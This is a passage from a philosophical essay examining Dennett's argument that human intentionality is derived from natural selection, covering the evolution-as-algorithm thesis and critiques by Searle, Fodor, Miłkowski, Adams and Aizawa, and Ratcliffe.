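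- If we group hearts by their function, we assume what we wanted to explain.
- If we group them by shape, we leave out malformed hearts, and we struggle to include both fish hearts and human ones.
- If we group them by descent, we have to put an eagle's wing in the same group as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

We could restrict the last group to recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks we can decide which ancestors count as recent only by asking what the trait was selected for, which is again asking about its function.

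A defender of Dennett can reply that we can trace a line of descent and find out which effects helped its forelimbs to spread at each period, without first deciding which forelimbs are wings. If having a function is just having such a history, the account is not circular. Nanay's more basic point still holds, because a trait can have a function without having derived aboutness, as a heart does.

Dennett responds to this worry by comparing natural selection with real engineers. Some engineers are brilliant, but others are "doltish and habit-bound" and adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them, and he thinks natural selection differs from these only in degree. The comparison works well for foresight and flexibility, which engineers plainly have to different degrees, but less well for representation, because even a dull engineer has some thought about the product and Dennett holds that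 natural selection has none. The second premise can therefore support the argument only if natural selection has, as Dennett believes, some aboutness of its own that doesn't require representation.

### No special authority and no deeper facts

Dennett suspects that his opponents resist the idea that we are artifacts because it has two consequences. The first is that we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean. The vending machine began to detect quarter-balboas without changing internally, and in principle the meaning of a person's thoughts could change in the same way without the person noticing. The second is that there are no deeper facts about what our thoughts mean for us to have authority over. When two accounts of what a brain state is for fit everything equally well, Dennett holds that neither is the right one, and he says the same about what the state means.

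Burge and Dretske can accept the first consequence, since both had already given up the idea that thinkers have guaranteed access to what fixes their meanings. Kripke is the clearest opponent. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, he discussed a rule, "quus", that agrees with addition for every sum a person has worked out so far but gives different answers for some others. If a calculator gives an odd answer, Kripke says, its designer's intentions settle whether it has malfunctioned. He found it "bizarre" to suppose that people have equally indirect access to whether they mean plus or quus. He offered this as a reply Wittgenstein might make to a sceptic, but expressed some sympathy with it. Searle and Fodor were reluctant to say they relied on special access to their own meanings. Dennett thinks Searle does rely on it, and that Fodor must either do the same or accept the appeals to evolution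 he dislikes.

All five philosophers resist the second consequence. Dretske hoped that learning could give a state one definite function. Fodor tried to explain error by looking at what causes thoughts, and said that the less "Pop-Darwinian apparatus" his account needed, the better. Burge pointed out that psychology attributes definite contents to people and seems to succeed, and he saw no good reason to treat these attributions as second-class.

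The first consequence does not depend on derivation. If a person's surroundings help to fix what her thoughts are about, she might be wrong about those surroundings even though her thoughts derive from nothing else. Bennett distinguishes the claim that a belief depends on an animal's relations to its environment from the claim that it borrows its aboutness from something else. He thinks some of Dennett's confidence in the second claim comes from his success in attacking people who deny both. Even if our thoughts depend on our surroundings, we may keep much of our authority about what we are thinking. If Jones's history determines that his thoughts are about horses, it does the same for his thought "I am thinking about horses", so that thought is still true.

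The second consequence depends on Dennett's step from "derived" to "indeterminate", and Bennett says he doesn't know what justifies it. Dennett's reason is that natural selection left no written plans that could settle a dispute about function. But the lack of a record might only limit what we can find out. As Millikan puts it, "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." Dennett would reply that even a complete history might fit two descriptions of what an organ is for. That may be true in some cases, but because of how selection works, not merely because our thoughts had a source.

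### The shopping list and the later versions

Dennett's essay compares the two shopping lists in terms of *intrinsic* intentionality. He argues that what the items mean, if anything, depends on "the role they play in the larger scheme of purposes", whether the list is on paper or in the shopper's head. This is persuasive, because it is hard to see what would make a pattern of brain activity about milk if we removed it from the shopper and kept it in a jar.

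It is less clear whether the list in the head has *derived* intentionality. The written word "milk" guides the shopper to the dairy shelf only because she can read and understand it, whereas her memory can guide her there directly. If the memory also needed a reader inside her head, that reader would need a memory of what the words meant, and the regress would return. It is also unclear whose purposes make up the larger scheme. The paper list serves the shopper's own plans, which are further thoughts of hers. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could remember where food was, but it did not favour a memory of two pints of milk and some batteries. Dennett can say that selection provided a general ability and experience supplied the details, but then experience partly determines what the memory is about.

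Dennett restated the argument in 1990 in "The Myth of Original Intentionality". According to a later blog post of the same title, he first separated his view from Searle's. Searle held that no digital computer of the kind then in use could produce intentionality. Dennett was willing to say that no such computer could produce thought as fast and intelligent as a human being's, which is a claim about performance. He then returned to the survival machines and repeated the comparison between the two shopping lists.

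The 1990 version adds an example, which Nanay quotes. Signals from the inner ear are about the direction of gravity and the body's acceleration. Dennett says they are about these things only because of the information they provide within the "artifact" and the way they help it preserve itself. He sees no room for any more absolute kind of aboutness. But he explains the signals' aboutness only by what they do, without appealing to anything earlier that was about gravity. Unless natural selection contributes some aboutness, the signals look like an example of original intentionality with a natural explanation. The essay's title is easier to defend if "original" means "intrinsic".

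Dennett (1995) returned to the robots in "The Evolution of Meanings", a chapter of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. In the next chapter he used them against the mathematician Roger Penrose, who had argued that natural selection could not have favoured an algorithm for mathematical insight. Dennett replied that it might have favoured algorithms for staying alive, which would have to recognise food, tell friends from enemies and distinguish good arguments from bad. An ability to recognise mathematical truths could be a by-product, just as our eyes can tell italics from bold type although they did not evolve to do so. This is a good answer to Penrose, but it also loosens the link between selection and content, since we can think about many things that made no difference to our ancestors' survival. Dennett discussed the subject again in "Original and Derived Intentionality", a section of *Kinds of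 Minds*.

### What thought experiments of this kind can establish

Dennett claims only that the robot story should "motivate, if not substantiate" his view. Like many of his examples, it is what he calls an intuition pump, a story meant to draw out a reaction. Williams and Barwich (2025) defend this method in *Science as Intuition Pump*. They argue that Dennett never treats an intuition as fixed evidence, because people's reactions reflect everyday ways of speaking that may ignore science. He treats it as something to test against what else we know and revise if necessary. His critics complain that he begs the question by deciding in advance which beliefs to revise.

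By his own method, Dennett can't object when someone revises the intuition that robots have only derived intentionality. His story works best as a test of consistency. It shows that Fodor and Searle can't deny the robot original intentionality just because someone designed it, since in a sense natural selection designed us. They have to explain why design by engineers matters and design by selection doesn't. One candidate explanation is that engineers have thoughts and natural selection has none.

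We can test that explanation by changing one detail. Suppose the sleeper knows nothing about engineering. He sets up an automatic factory that builds thousands of robots with random control systems, sends them out, and copies the ones that keep their dummy capsules safe, making small random changes each time. After many rounds he climbs into one of the survivors. He wanted to be safe, but nobody ever thought about what the robot's internal states should represent. If those states seem to be about sunlight and rival robots without depending on the sleeper's thoughts, we should conclude that the first robot's aboutness looked borrowed because of its engineers' thoughts, and not because of design in general.

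## Testing the claim that evolution is an algorithm

The sleeper's automatic factory needed no engineer with ideas about robots, because it only had to build, test and copy thousands of times. In the second chapter of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett argues that natural selection made living things by repeating a similar cycle that nobody set up, and he calls such a process an algorithm. If a process without thoughts can produce good design, it could end the regress, because there would be no designer whose thoughts needed a source for their aboutness.

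### What makes a process algorithmic

Dennett defines an algorithm as a formal process that always yields a certain sort of result when it runs. Long division and sorting a list of words alphabetically are examples. Algorithms work in any material that allows the steps to happen, a property he calls *substrate neutrality*. People can do long division in pencil or in neon lights. Nobody has to write the rules down. For example, the organisers of a knockout tennis tournament could fence off the courts so that the only exit from each one led the winner to the next match.

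The steps also require no intelligence. A recipe for great chefs might tell them to poach the fish in wine until it is almost done, but an algorithm has to specify which bottle to open and how much wine to pour. Finally, the results are guaranteed, in the sense that an algorithm always does whatever it does if nothing goes wrong. Some computer scientists reserve the word "algorithm" for procedures that are certain to stop. Dennett drops that requirement, and he has to, because evolution has no last step.

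Dennett finds the same kind of guarantee in Darwin's summary of natural selection. Given variation, inheritance and a struggle to survive, individuals with useful variations will "assuredly" have the best chance of surviving and will "tend" to have offspring like themselves. The guarantee holds only if those conditions are met. Dennett illustrates this with the stock-market rule "buy low, sell high". Everyone who follows it gets rich, but nobody can be sure of following it until it is too late. Darwin therefore had to show that his conditions hold in nature, which took up most of the *Origin of Species*.

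### A tournament that someone has to win

Suppose 1,024 people enter a knockout coin-tossing contest. In each match one player tosses, the other calls, and the loser is eliminated. The first round leaves 512 players, the second leaves 256, and after ten rounds one player remains, who has won ten times in a row. Any particular entrant has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of doing this, yet somebody is certain to. Dennett points out that a gambler with 1,024 accomplices could safely bet on producing a person who wins ten tosses in a row, as long as he did not have to say in advance who it would be.

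Dennett uses the contest to correct a common misunderstanding of Darwin. A winner who thinks the tournament had to produce *him* is mistaken, because it guaranteed only that someone would win. People make the same mistake if they think that evolution is a procedure for producing human beings. An algorithmic process may have produced us, but Dennett agrees with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould that our species would almost certainly not appear if the history of life ran again.

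The coin-tossing champion has no talent for coin-tossing, and is as likely as anyone else to lose the next toss. Natural selection can improve organisms only if success depends on something that lasts and that offspring can inherit, as success at tennis depends on skill. Even then, the best competitor often loses. If a tennis player had a 60 per cent chance of beating each opponent, her chance of winning ten matches in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165. That is about six times better than a coin-tosser's chance, but she would still probably lose in an early round. Selection also needs conditions to stay fairly stable if it is to improve organisms. Dennett imagines a tournament with one round each of tennis, chess, golf and billiards, whose winner might not be especially good at any of them.

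Natural selection guarantees a tendency for inherited advantages to spread when the conditions hold. It does not guarantee that a useful mutation will occur, that organisms will become more complex, or that a species will survive, let alone that minds will evolve.

### Finding a phrase by selection

The tournament only picks a winner from existing competitors. Selection can explain an eye only if it also builds on its earlier results. Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a computer program that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each could be any of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space). That makes 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings. A computer that tried a billion random strings a second would take, on average, about 4 × 10²³ years to hit the right one, while the universe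 is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Dawkins's program starts with a random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It keeps the copy most like a target string and repeats the process with that copy. In the runs he described, it reached the target within about 65 generations.

The program is so much faster than random guessing because it keeps partial successes. A random guess has to get all 28 characters right at once, so the odds against each one multiply. If someone could check each position separately, 28 × 27 = 756 guesses would always be enough. The program compares whole strings instead, but it gets a similar benefit because each new correct letter gives the next generation a better start.

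As Dawkins acknowledged, however, the programmer supplied the target. A string with twenty correct letters is still gibberish, and the program keeps it only because it is closer to the line the programmer chose. Nature has no picture of a finished eye to compare with a half-finished one. Each stage has to benefit the animal at the time, or at least do little harm. A patch of light-sensitive skin, for example, can help an animal notice a shadow, whatever eyes its descendants may have.

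The same problem affects most programs that engineers base on evolution. Miłkowski (2009), in *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, notes that these programs rely on a "fitness function", a rule that a programmer has to write to score each candidate solution. No such scores exist in nature. If we replace the rule with an instruction to let the environment select, he says, we only restate what biologists already knew. The phrase-matching program is therefore good evidence that cumulative selection is powerful, but it can't show that selection supplies a goal of its own. Any aboutness in its output comes from the English language and the person who typed in the phrase.

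### From mindless steps to design

Dennett distinguishes order from design. The solar system is orderly, but it isn't for anything, whereas an eye is for seeing. People once thought that only a mind could turn order into design. As Dennett presents it, Darwin's answer was that ordinary physical regularity and enough time were enough. *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001), his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, describes this process as a wasteful search that automatically keeps its lucky accidents. Because organisms copy what works, the results can accumulate. Dennett calls the results that speed up later search "cranes". A "skyhook" would be a miraculous leap to a good design with no such history behind it, and Dennett says that Darwinism does without them.

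In 1868 a hostile critic, Robert MacKenzie, complained that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance" took over the work of "Absolute Wisdom". According to Darwin, he said, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett replied that this was exactly right. He later called the idea "competence without comprehension", and credited the computing pioneer Alan Turing with a matching discovery, that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

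The slogan applies both to natural selection and to its products. Selection produced the cuckoo without understanding birds, and a newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest without understanding why this helps it. But something is competent only if it succeeds by some standard. A calculator succeeds by giving the correct answer, which people wanted before they built it. For the cuckoo, the only obvious source of a standard is the fact that its ancestors left more offspring by behaving this way. Whether that fact gives selection itself any purpose is a further question.

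A process made of mindless steps can still have an intelligent author. People invented long division, and Dennett remarks that the inventor of the automatic door was intelligent. The botanist Asa Gray, an early supporter of Darwin, thought that God had planned the variations and foreseen how natural laws would select among them. Darwin wrote to Gray that he was inclined to see everything as the result of "designed laws", with the details left to chance. The argument shows that eyes do not need a designer, but it leaves open whether the laws of nature had one. Nobody in the dispute over derived intentionality relies on such a designer.

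### The comparison with critics of artificial intelligence

Dennett sees MacKenzie's outrage repeated in attacks on artificial intelligence. He quotes a creationist leaflet that asks whether there is any building without a builder or any painting without a painter, and invites anyone who answers yes to "give details". He thinks Searle's best-known argument is a version of the same challenge. In Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett answers that biologists who can't yet explain the evolution of some organ don't give up, because they have explained so many others. He thinks researchers in artificial intelligence can likewise admit that their models are too simple without conceding that their project is impossible.

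The comparison is fair to critics who merely find it incredible that mindless parts could make up a mind, but less fair to Searle. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) treats evolution as something no educated person can reject, and says that it produced nervous systems that cause consciousness, which brings intentionality with it. He therefore accepts that a mindless process made minds, but denies that a program alone is enough to make one. The Chinese Room raises that question whether or not anyone wrote the program. Darwin's theory explains how minds could have arisen from things without minds, but not which features of a brain make it a mind or whether a computer could share them.

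### Whether "algorithm" adds anything to "mechanical process"

Waves sort the grains of sand on a beach by size. A blacksmith strengthens a blade by repeatedly heating it and letting it cool, because the heat breaks up weak arrangements of crystals and gives them a chance to form stronger ones. Dennett counts both processes as algorithmic, and he guesses that we could treat any process this way. Several reviewers, including Fodor, objected that his claim about evolution was therefore trivial.

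Miłkowski agrees that it is trivial if it means only that an algorithm could describe what happens. He points out that opening a tin has all three of Dennett's features. A hand-operated tin opener works as well as an electric one, the job takes no intelligence, and the tin ends up open. But a tin opener isn't a computer. For a process to *carry out* a computation, Miłkowski requires among other things that:

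- the steps of the computation match real causes and effects in the system;
- we can identify the system's boundaries and its outputs without already treating it as a computer;
- the description as a computation is simpler than a physical description, and explains or predicts something new.

He doubts that evolution meets the last of these conditions. Researchers have simulated how bacteria respond to antibiotics, but a simulation produces a description of resistant bacteria, not actual bacteria.

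Dennett can give up the stronger claim without much loss. His case for design without a designer requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, whether or not these count as a computation. The word "algorithm" is still useful because it draws attention to a pattern that different materials can share. For example, engineers copied the blacksmith's method in "simulated annealing", in which a program repeatedly breaks up and rebuilds a solution to a problem. Similarly, Darwin could describe selection without knowing what genes were made of.

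The geneticist H. Allen Orr attacked this last point when he reviewed Dennett's book in the *Boston Review*. He argued that the material of inheritance matters a great deal, because evolution would soon stop if the contributions of two parents blended like paint. If one animal were ten centimetres taller than the rest of its population, blending would make its offspring five centimetres taller than average and its grandchildren two and a half. After ten generations the advantage would be about a tenth of a millimetre, and selection would have almost nothing to work on. Genes prevent this because they pass from parent to child intact.

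Dennett (1996), in *One Fan's Pratfalls*, replied that blending is a fault in the code, not the material, and would ruin evolution in a computer as surely as in animals. Mendel, who worked out the rules of inheritance, knew nothing about DNA, and neither did the biologists who combined his rules with Darwin's theory around 1930. Dennett is right about this, but the example counts against the guarantee. Darwin's summary mentions a "strong principle of inheritance" without saying that traits must not blend, so his conditions could all have held while selection achieved very little. It took about seventy years to find and repair this gap in an argument that seemed to follow from first principles.

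### Chance and drift

A process can involve chance and still be an algorithm. Someone doing long division may have to guess whether the divisor goes in six times or seven, and Dennett notes that the guess can be random because the method corrects it. But correct division gives the same answer whatever the first guess, while an early accident in evolution can permanently change the outcome. Gould argued for this reason that an algorithm of natural selection could never yield the actual history of life, with its meteor strikes and other accidents. Miłkowski answers that we can treat the accidents as inputs. We can then still describe evolution as an algorithm, but most of what makes the history of life distinctive is in the inputs.

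In genetic drift, a gene becomes more or less common by chance. This closely resembles the coin-tossing contest. Suppose a population stays at 512 animals, each with two copies of a gene, and all 1,024 copies work equally well. Some animals will happen to leave more offspring than others. If no new mutations occur, the descendants of one copy are certain to replace all the rest eventually, although each copy has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being that one. Luck matters even when one version is better. In a large population, a new mutation that increases the number of offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to every member.

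Orr criticised Dennett for leaving out the biologist Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which holds that drift causes most evolution at the molecular level. Dennett replied that the theory concerns genetic differences that do not affect how the organism works, and Orr himself had said that the dispute about it has no bearing on design. That is a reasonable defence of the omission. But drift has all the features that Dennett uses to define an algorithm, since it can happen in any copying system, its steps are mindless, and its result is assured. Drift does not produce eyes, so an explanation of design has to appeal to selection, and calling the process algorithmic does not distinguish selection from drift.

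### Whether computation and function exist without observers

Searle's objection would apply even to a better definition of "algorithm". In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) observes that a computer contains voltages rather than zeros and ones, and that people decide to treat one voltage level as 0 and another as 1. He concludes that almost anything could count as a computer. For example, he says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He also concludes that physics alone never makes a process a computation, because computation depends on someone who interprets physical states as symbols.

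Preston separates these two arguments, and they call for different replies. Miłkowski answers the argument about the wall by requiring that a computer's states cause one another in the right way. The wall has nothing like a keyboard or a display, and anyone who picks out a suitable pattern of molecules is making up the match afterwards. Searle thought a stricter definition would probably solve this problem but not the second one. Miłkowski replies to the second argument that programs depend on our choices no more than other mathematical properties that scientists ascribe to objects. For example, we choose the kilogram as a unit, but we do not choose how heavy a stone is.

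Even if Searle is right that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, natural selection does not. Faster antelopes escaped from predators long before anyone could interpret them as symbols. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Selection can likewise happen in various materials, but only if some things actually make copies of themselves and some of the differences between them affect how many copies they make.

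Searle's view of functions is a bigger threat. He says in the 1990 paper that hearts "intrinsically pump blood", but he holds that pumping is the heart's *function* only relative to observers. *Screwdriver Philosophy* explains that for Searle, people assign all functions, including biological ones. Tieffenbach adds that, for Searle, we give a screwdriver its function for our practical purposes, whereas the heart's function is part of our theory of the heart. On this view, the heart would pump whatever we thought, but if we valued thumping noises above survival, we could just as well say that its function was to thump.

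If that is correct, evolution cannot end the regress in the way Dennett wants. Our thoughts would get their aboutness from biological functions that themselves depend on our thoughts, so nothing would explain why there is any aboutness at all.

Defenders of biological functions can point out that selection favoured pumping blood in fish hundreds of millions of years before there were biologists to assign functions. Searle can accept this and still say that words like "function" and "malfunction" add our own preference for survival. The two sides then disagree about whether a history of selection is enough to make some outcomes failures. Fodor came to doubt that such a history even determines which effect was selected for.

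In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, a review of Dennett's book, Fodor (1996) argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything evolutionary theory describes, partly because natural selection represents nothing. In his reply, *Granny versus Mother Nature*, Dennett accused Fodor of missing the chief beauty of Darwin's idea, which is that it can explain how meaning comes in small steps from what has no meaning, as life came from what was not alive. *Darwin's Algorithm, Natural Selective History, and Intentionality Naturalized* (2020) traces the dispute largely to the two men's different ideas of what the theory of natural selection includes and what a theory of intentionality has to explain.

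Dennett's reply to Fodor is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a mind could give rise to a mind. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that human aboutness is derived, because the first aboutness to arise from processes that had none would be original.

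## Whether natural selection itself has intentionality

Our thoughts can derive their intentionality from natural selection only if natural selection itself has intentionality. Whether or not it does, anyone who thinks that original intentionality is a myth faces a problem.

If natural selection literally has intentionality, that intentionality is original, since nobody in this dispute believes that an earlier mind gave it to selection. If talk of what selection "wants" is only figurative, our thoughts may still owe their existence to selection, but they can't get their aboutness from it as a map does from a cartographer. Their aboutness is then original by definition, unless it derives from something else. Some of a person's thoughts may derive their aboutness from other people's, as when a child learns who Napoleon was, but the same question then arises about the first creature whose states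 were about anything.

### Dennett's answer in 1988

Dennett saw the difficulty when he considered genes as the source, and asked, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He answered by turning from genes to selection itself. According to Dennett, natural selection can "choose" a design for one reason rather than another without representing either the choice or the reason, even unconsciously. He writes, "Nature appreciated these reasons without representing them."

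When Dennett writes that selection "recognizes" the value of a design, he means only that organisms with that design leave more copies of it. The process looks more intelligent than it is because we see only its successes. All the bad designs may have arisen too, but they left no descendants.

Dennett concludes that the regress ends in "a blind and unrepresenting source". If anything has original intentionality, he says, "the intentionality of natural selection deserves the honor." He calls this intentionality "just as real" as ours and says we overlook it because selection works on such a different scale of time and size.

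Dennett seems to clearly choose the literal answer here, but the end of the essay suggests otherwise. He writes there that nature never commits itself to any particular function, and that all claims about biological functions "depend on the mind-set of the intentional stance". His later work moves closer to the metaphorical answer. According to a review in Public Discourse, he holds that selection mindlessly uncovers "reasons without reasoners" but is not an agent with purposes.

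Nanay remarks that the phrase "the intentionality of natural selection" would scandalise most biologists. He thinks Dennett needn't worry about this, as long as selection explains our intentionality the way a programmer's design explains a computer's. But Dennett does need natural selection to have intentionality, because nothing can derive its intentionality from a source that has none.

### Reasons that nobody had in mind

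A young cuckoo has a good reason to push its host's eggs out of the nest, because the chicks would compete with it for food. Neither the cuckoo nor its foster parents know this, and natural selection doesn't represent anything, so nobody had the reason in mind. Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*. He contrasts the cuckoo with a human murderer who knows exactly what he is doing and why, and he expects many cases in between, in which an animal partly understands the point of what it does.

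The idea of free-floating rationales is useful, but it doesn't show that selection has aboutness. A collapsed bridge gives a driver a reason to stop, whether or not the driver knows about it, and the bridge isn't about anything. In the same way, the fact that rival chicks eat food was a reason to push eggs out of the nest long before anyone thought about it. Reasons like these could exist in a world without any aboutness. If selection has intentionality, it must lie in the way selection responds to reasons, not in the reasons themselves.

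Selection also seems to fail the test of being able to get things wrong. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For most of their history that was the sea, but now street lamps lead some of them inland. The hatchlings make a mistake, but selection did not, because it favoured the habit for having worked in the past and made no prediction that beaches would stay dark. When a harmful trait spreads by chance, biologists call this drift rather than a misjudgement.

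Dennett can answer that he never said selection represents anything. He then needs to explain how something can have aboutness if it represents nothing and cannot be in error. His argument about a self-correcting enzyme comes closest to explaining this.

### The enzyme that corrects its own errors

Cells build proteins from amino acids, and each kind of amino acid has an enzyme, called a synthetase, that prepares it for use. The synthetase for isoleucine sometimes picks up valine, a slightly smaller molecule. It usually breaks down the faulty product before it can enter a protein, and only about one error in 3,000 remains. In his textbook *Biochemistry*, Lubert Stryer explains that the synthetase "corrects its own errors" and asks how it avoids breaking down the "desired" compound.

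The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg quoted these passages and pointed out a difference between the enzyme and a thinker. A hope about Jones need not be a hope about the Mad Strangler, even if they are the same man. We can test for this feature by replacing one description of a thing with another and seeing whether the sentence might become false. Sentences about the enzyme stay true. If it breaks down a certain compound, and a student drew that compound on a blackboard this morning, then it breaks down the compound that the student drew. The enzyme reacts to size and shape, and doesn't treat the compound *as* an error.

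Dennett accepts this about the enzyme but says the missing feature reappears at a deeper level, in natural selection. The enzyme's ability spread only because the compounds it removed were errors. The enzyme has "no inkling that it is correcting errors qua errors", he writes, but "Mother Nature does!" He compares selection with King George IV, who wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley* without wondering whether Scott was Scott. Selection "desired" that isoleucine be the compound used at this step, without "desiring" that isoleucine be isoleucine.

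He thinks that anyone who says eyes are for seeing must accept this, because that claim implies selection *for* seeing, and sentences about "selection for" fail the replacement test just as sentences about hopes do. Biologists who want to avoid the conclusion would have to stop talking about functions altogether, because "there is no stable intermediate position".

Dennett is right that these sentences fail the test, but so do many ordinary explanations that have nothing to do with minds. Suppose a 13-amp fuse blows when a 20-amp current passes through it, and the same current runs the heaters in a workshop. The fuse blew because the current was over 13 amps, not because the current was running the heaters, since a weaker current could have run smaller heaters without blowing the fuse. Both descriptions of the current are true, but only the first explains why the fuse blew, even though neither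 the fuse nor the current is about anything. "Selection for" may fail the test simply because it refers to causes, and a cause produces its effect through some of its features and not others.

There is therefore an intermediate position. Proteins with valine in the wrong place worked badly, so cells whose enzymes removed it left more descendants. This explains what the enzyme is for without implying that anything recognised an error. Dennett objects that if we avoid intentional language, our descriptions become cumbersome and we miss a pattern that allows predictions. That objection is fair for a description that follows every molecule, but this two-step account is short and covers any enzyme that removes valine in this way.

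In a footnote, Dennett suggests that natural selection may involve some representation after all. Animals that can learn sometimes take up a new behaviour before genes that favour it have spread. Jonathan Schull argued that a species tests its options in this way, and Dennett says we could describe its subpopulations as having "evaluated" particular designs. But the individual animals do the testing, and they can do it only once selection has produced animals that learn, so this testing can't be how aboutness began.

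### Coming from something and getting content from it

Dennett likes to compare the origin of meaning to the origin of life, but the comparison counts against calling our intentionality derived. Every organism alive today descends from earlier ones, and the earliest came from chemicals that were not alive. Nobody concludes from this that we have only "derived life", or that the chemicals must have been alive in some less obvious way.

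The philosopher Fred Adams made the distinction explicit in a comment on a blog post, *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009). Content is *causally* derived if some causal process produced the first mind that had it. It is *semantically* derived if one mind imposes a meaning on a symbol, so that the symbol means what that mind intended and not what its user represents with it. Adams thinks Dennett blurs the two. He holds that the first mind on Earth had causes, like everything else, but that its content was not semantically derived, because there were no other "meaners" for it to come from.

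A defender of Dennett could reply that selection not only produced brains but also, if teleosemantics is correct, helped to determine what their states are about. A toad's brain state may represent food because similar states helped earlier toads to eat. But the state still doesn't derive its content from something that already has content. The theory appeals to the fact that earlier toads ate and reproduced, and that fact isn't about anything. A successful theory of this kind would therefore explain how original intentionality arises.

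John Haugeland's stricter standard for derivation would settle the matter faster. The blog post quotes his comparison with photocopies, in which a photocopied image must ultimately come from an image that is not a photocopy. A commenter on the post found a footnote in which Haugeland counts intentionality as derivative only if it comes from something with the *same* content. A thought about Paris can't derive from selection in this sense, because selection was never about Paris. Dennett counted Haugeland as an ally, yet Haugeland concluded that some intentionality must be original.

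Haugeland's standard for derived intentionality may be too strict. Another comment on the post points out that a person's concept of a horse depends on perceptual states, which plausibly have their own contents, such as shapes and edges. The concept is still original by Haugeland's standard, because those states are not about horses. But it is derived by Oreffo's broader definition if the contents of those states help determine the concept's content. Much of human thought might then be derived, but from other states of the same person. Original intentionality would lie in perception, and selection would still not be its source.

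### Adams and Aizawa's four claims

Adams and Ken Aizawa replied to "The Myth of Original Intentionality" in a 2005 paper, *Defending Non-Derived Content*. They find four claims in Dennett's essay:

- Human beings lack original intentionality.
- Human beings have only derived intentionality.
- There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
- Original intentionality does not exist.

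They argue that Dennett fails to establish any of these four claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also not all consistent with one another. Someone who rejects the distinction can't also say that all human intentionality falls on one side of it. And if human beings lacked original intentionality, it wouldn't follow that nothing has it, since selection might, or the first fish. In 1988 Dennett said that our intentionality is derived but allowed that selection might have the original kind, so his own argument doesn't support the strongest claim, that original intentionality doesn't exist.

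Adams and Aizawa add that their case doesn't depend on thoughts being the first things to have content. Someone might believe that meaningful signals came first and gave thoughts their content. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for predators above and below, and perhaps these began as involuntary responses. The calls would then have content that didn't derive from the content of anything else, which Dennett says can't exist. Adams and Aizawa also deny that whatever we know innately is there for our genes to use, because genes don't consult anything in the brain the way people consult a map.

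Showing that Dennett's arguments fail doesn't show that thoughts have underived content. Adams supports that further claim by appealing to theories like Dretske's and Fodor's, on which a symbol gets its meaning from causal connections with the things it is about. In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa don't commit to any such theory, and that none of the available ones explains how we can think about something like the number π. This is a serious gap in their account of the mind, but it doesn't help Dennett much, because a critic can deny that selection has any intentionality to pass on to us without knowing exactly how ours arose.

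Menary also notes that Adams and Aizawa allow that a thought and a spoken sentence can have the same content and differ only in how they got it. He infers that whether content is derived does not matter for deciding what counts as thinking. If he is right, this dispute matters less than either side supposes, because a thought with derived content would still be a thought.

In *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance* (1994), Foss defends original intentionality. He agrees that our capacity for thought evolved but argues that we are still "Unmeant Meaners", beings who mean things though nothing meant us. His main aim is to find out whether treating evolution as an agent helps explain where intentionality came from. This is a good test of Dennett's proposal, and the proposal seems to fail it. If we already know that animals that noticed food left more offspring,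 adding that Mother Nature wanted them to notice it does not further explain why their descendants do.

David Beisecker's 2002 paper *Dennett and the Quest for Real Meaning* focuses on what "original" means. Dennett used his thought experiments to argue that we represent the world in fundamentally the same way as frogs and thermostats. Beisecker replies that original intentionality, once properly clarified, is much less of a myth than Dennett claims. Dennett's vending machine example partly supports Beisecker, because moving the machine to Panama counts against intrinsic intentionality but not against original intentionality.

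### The circle of interpreters

Dennett might refuse to choose between the literal and the metaphorical. The 2009 blog post calls him "something of a fictionalist", who thinks that taking the intentional stance creates no intentionality of either kind, although the stance responds to real patterns. Selection would then have purposes in the only sense in which anything does, because an interpreter can usefully describe it that way. But this seems to lead in a circle:

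- Our states are about things because natural selection had purposes when it shaped us.
- Selection has purposes only because interpreters take the intentional stance towards it.
- We are the interpreters, and to take a stance towards something we must have thoughts about it.

If our aboutness comes from natural selection, and natural selection has purposes only in the eyes of observers like us, then our aboutness rests on itself. *does teleology hang on in venice*, a blog post by a critic of purposive language in biology, states the second premise, that natural selection only appears purposive to observers, who really do have purposes. Unlike a biologist, Dennett can't take the observers' purposes for granted, because he set out to explain them.

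Ratcliffe (2001), in *A Kantian stance on the intentional stance*, develops this into an objection to Dennett's whole project. He reads Dennett as trying to justify our use of intentional concepts objectively, without relying on those concepts. He argues that this fails because Dennett has to take the intentional stance at the outset to make sense of design in nature, and can never drop it afterwards.

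Ratcliffe finds almost the same position in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. Kant held that we can't understand organisms without the idea of a purpose. *A Kantian Stance on Teleology in Biology* (Cohen, 2007) quotes his view that organisms give science its basis for talking of purposes at all. Yet Kant also insisted on mechanical explanation: "Without mechanism we cannot gain insight into the nature of things". He could treat purpose as a way we have to think about organisms because he wasn't using the purposes of nature to explain the human mind. Dennett does use them to explain the mind, and Ratcliffe concludes that Dennett's naturalism is untenable.

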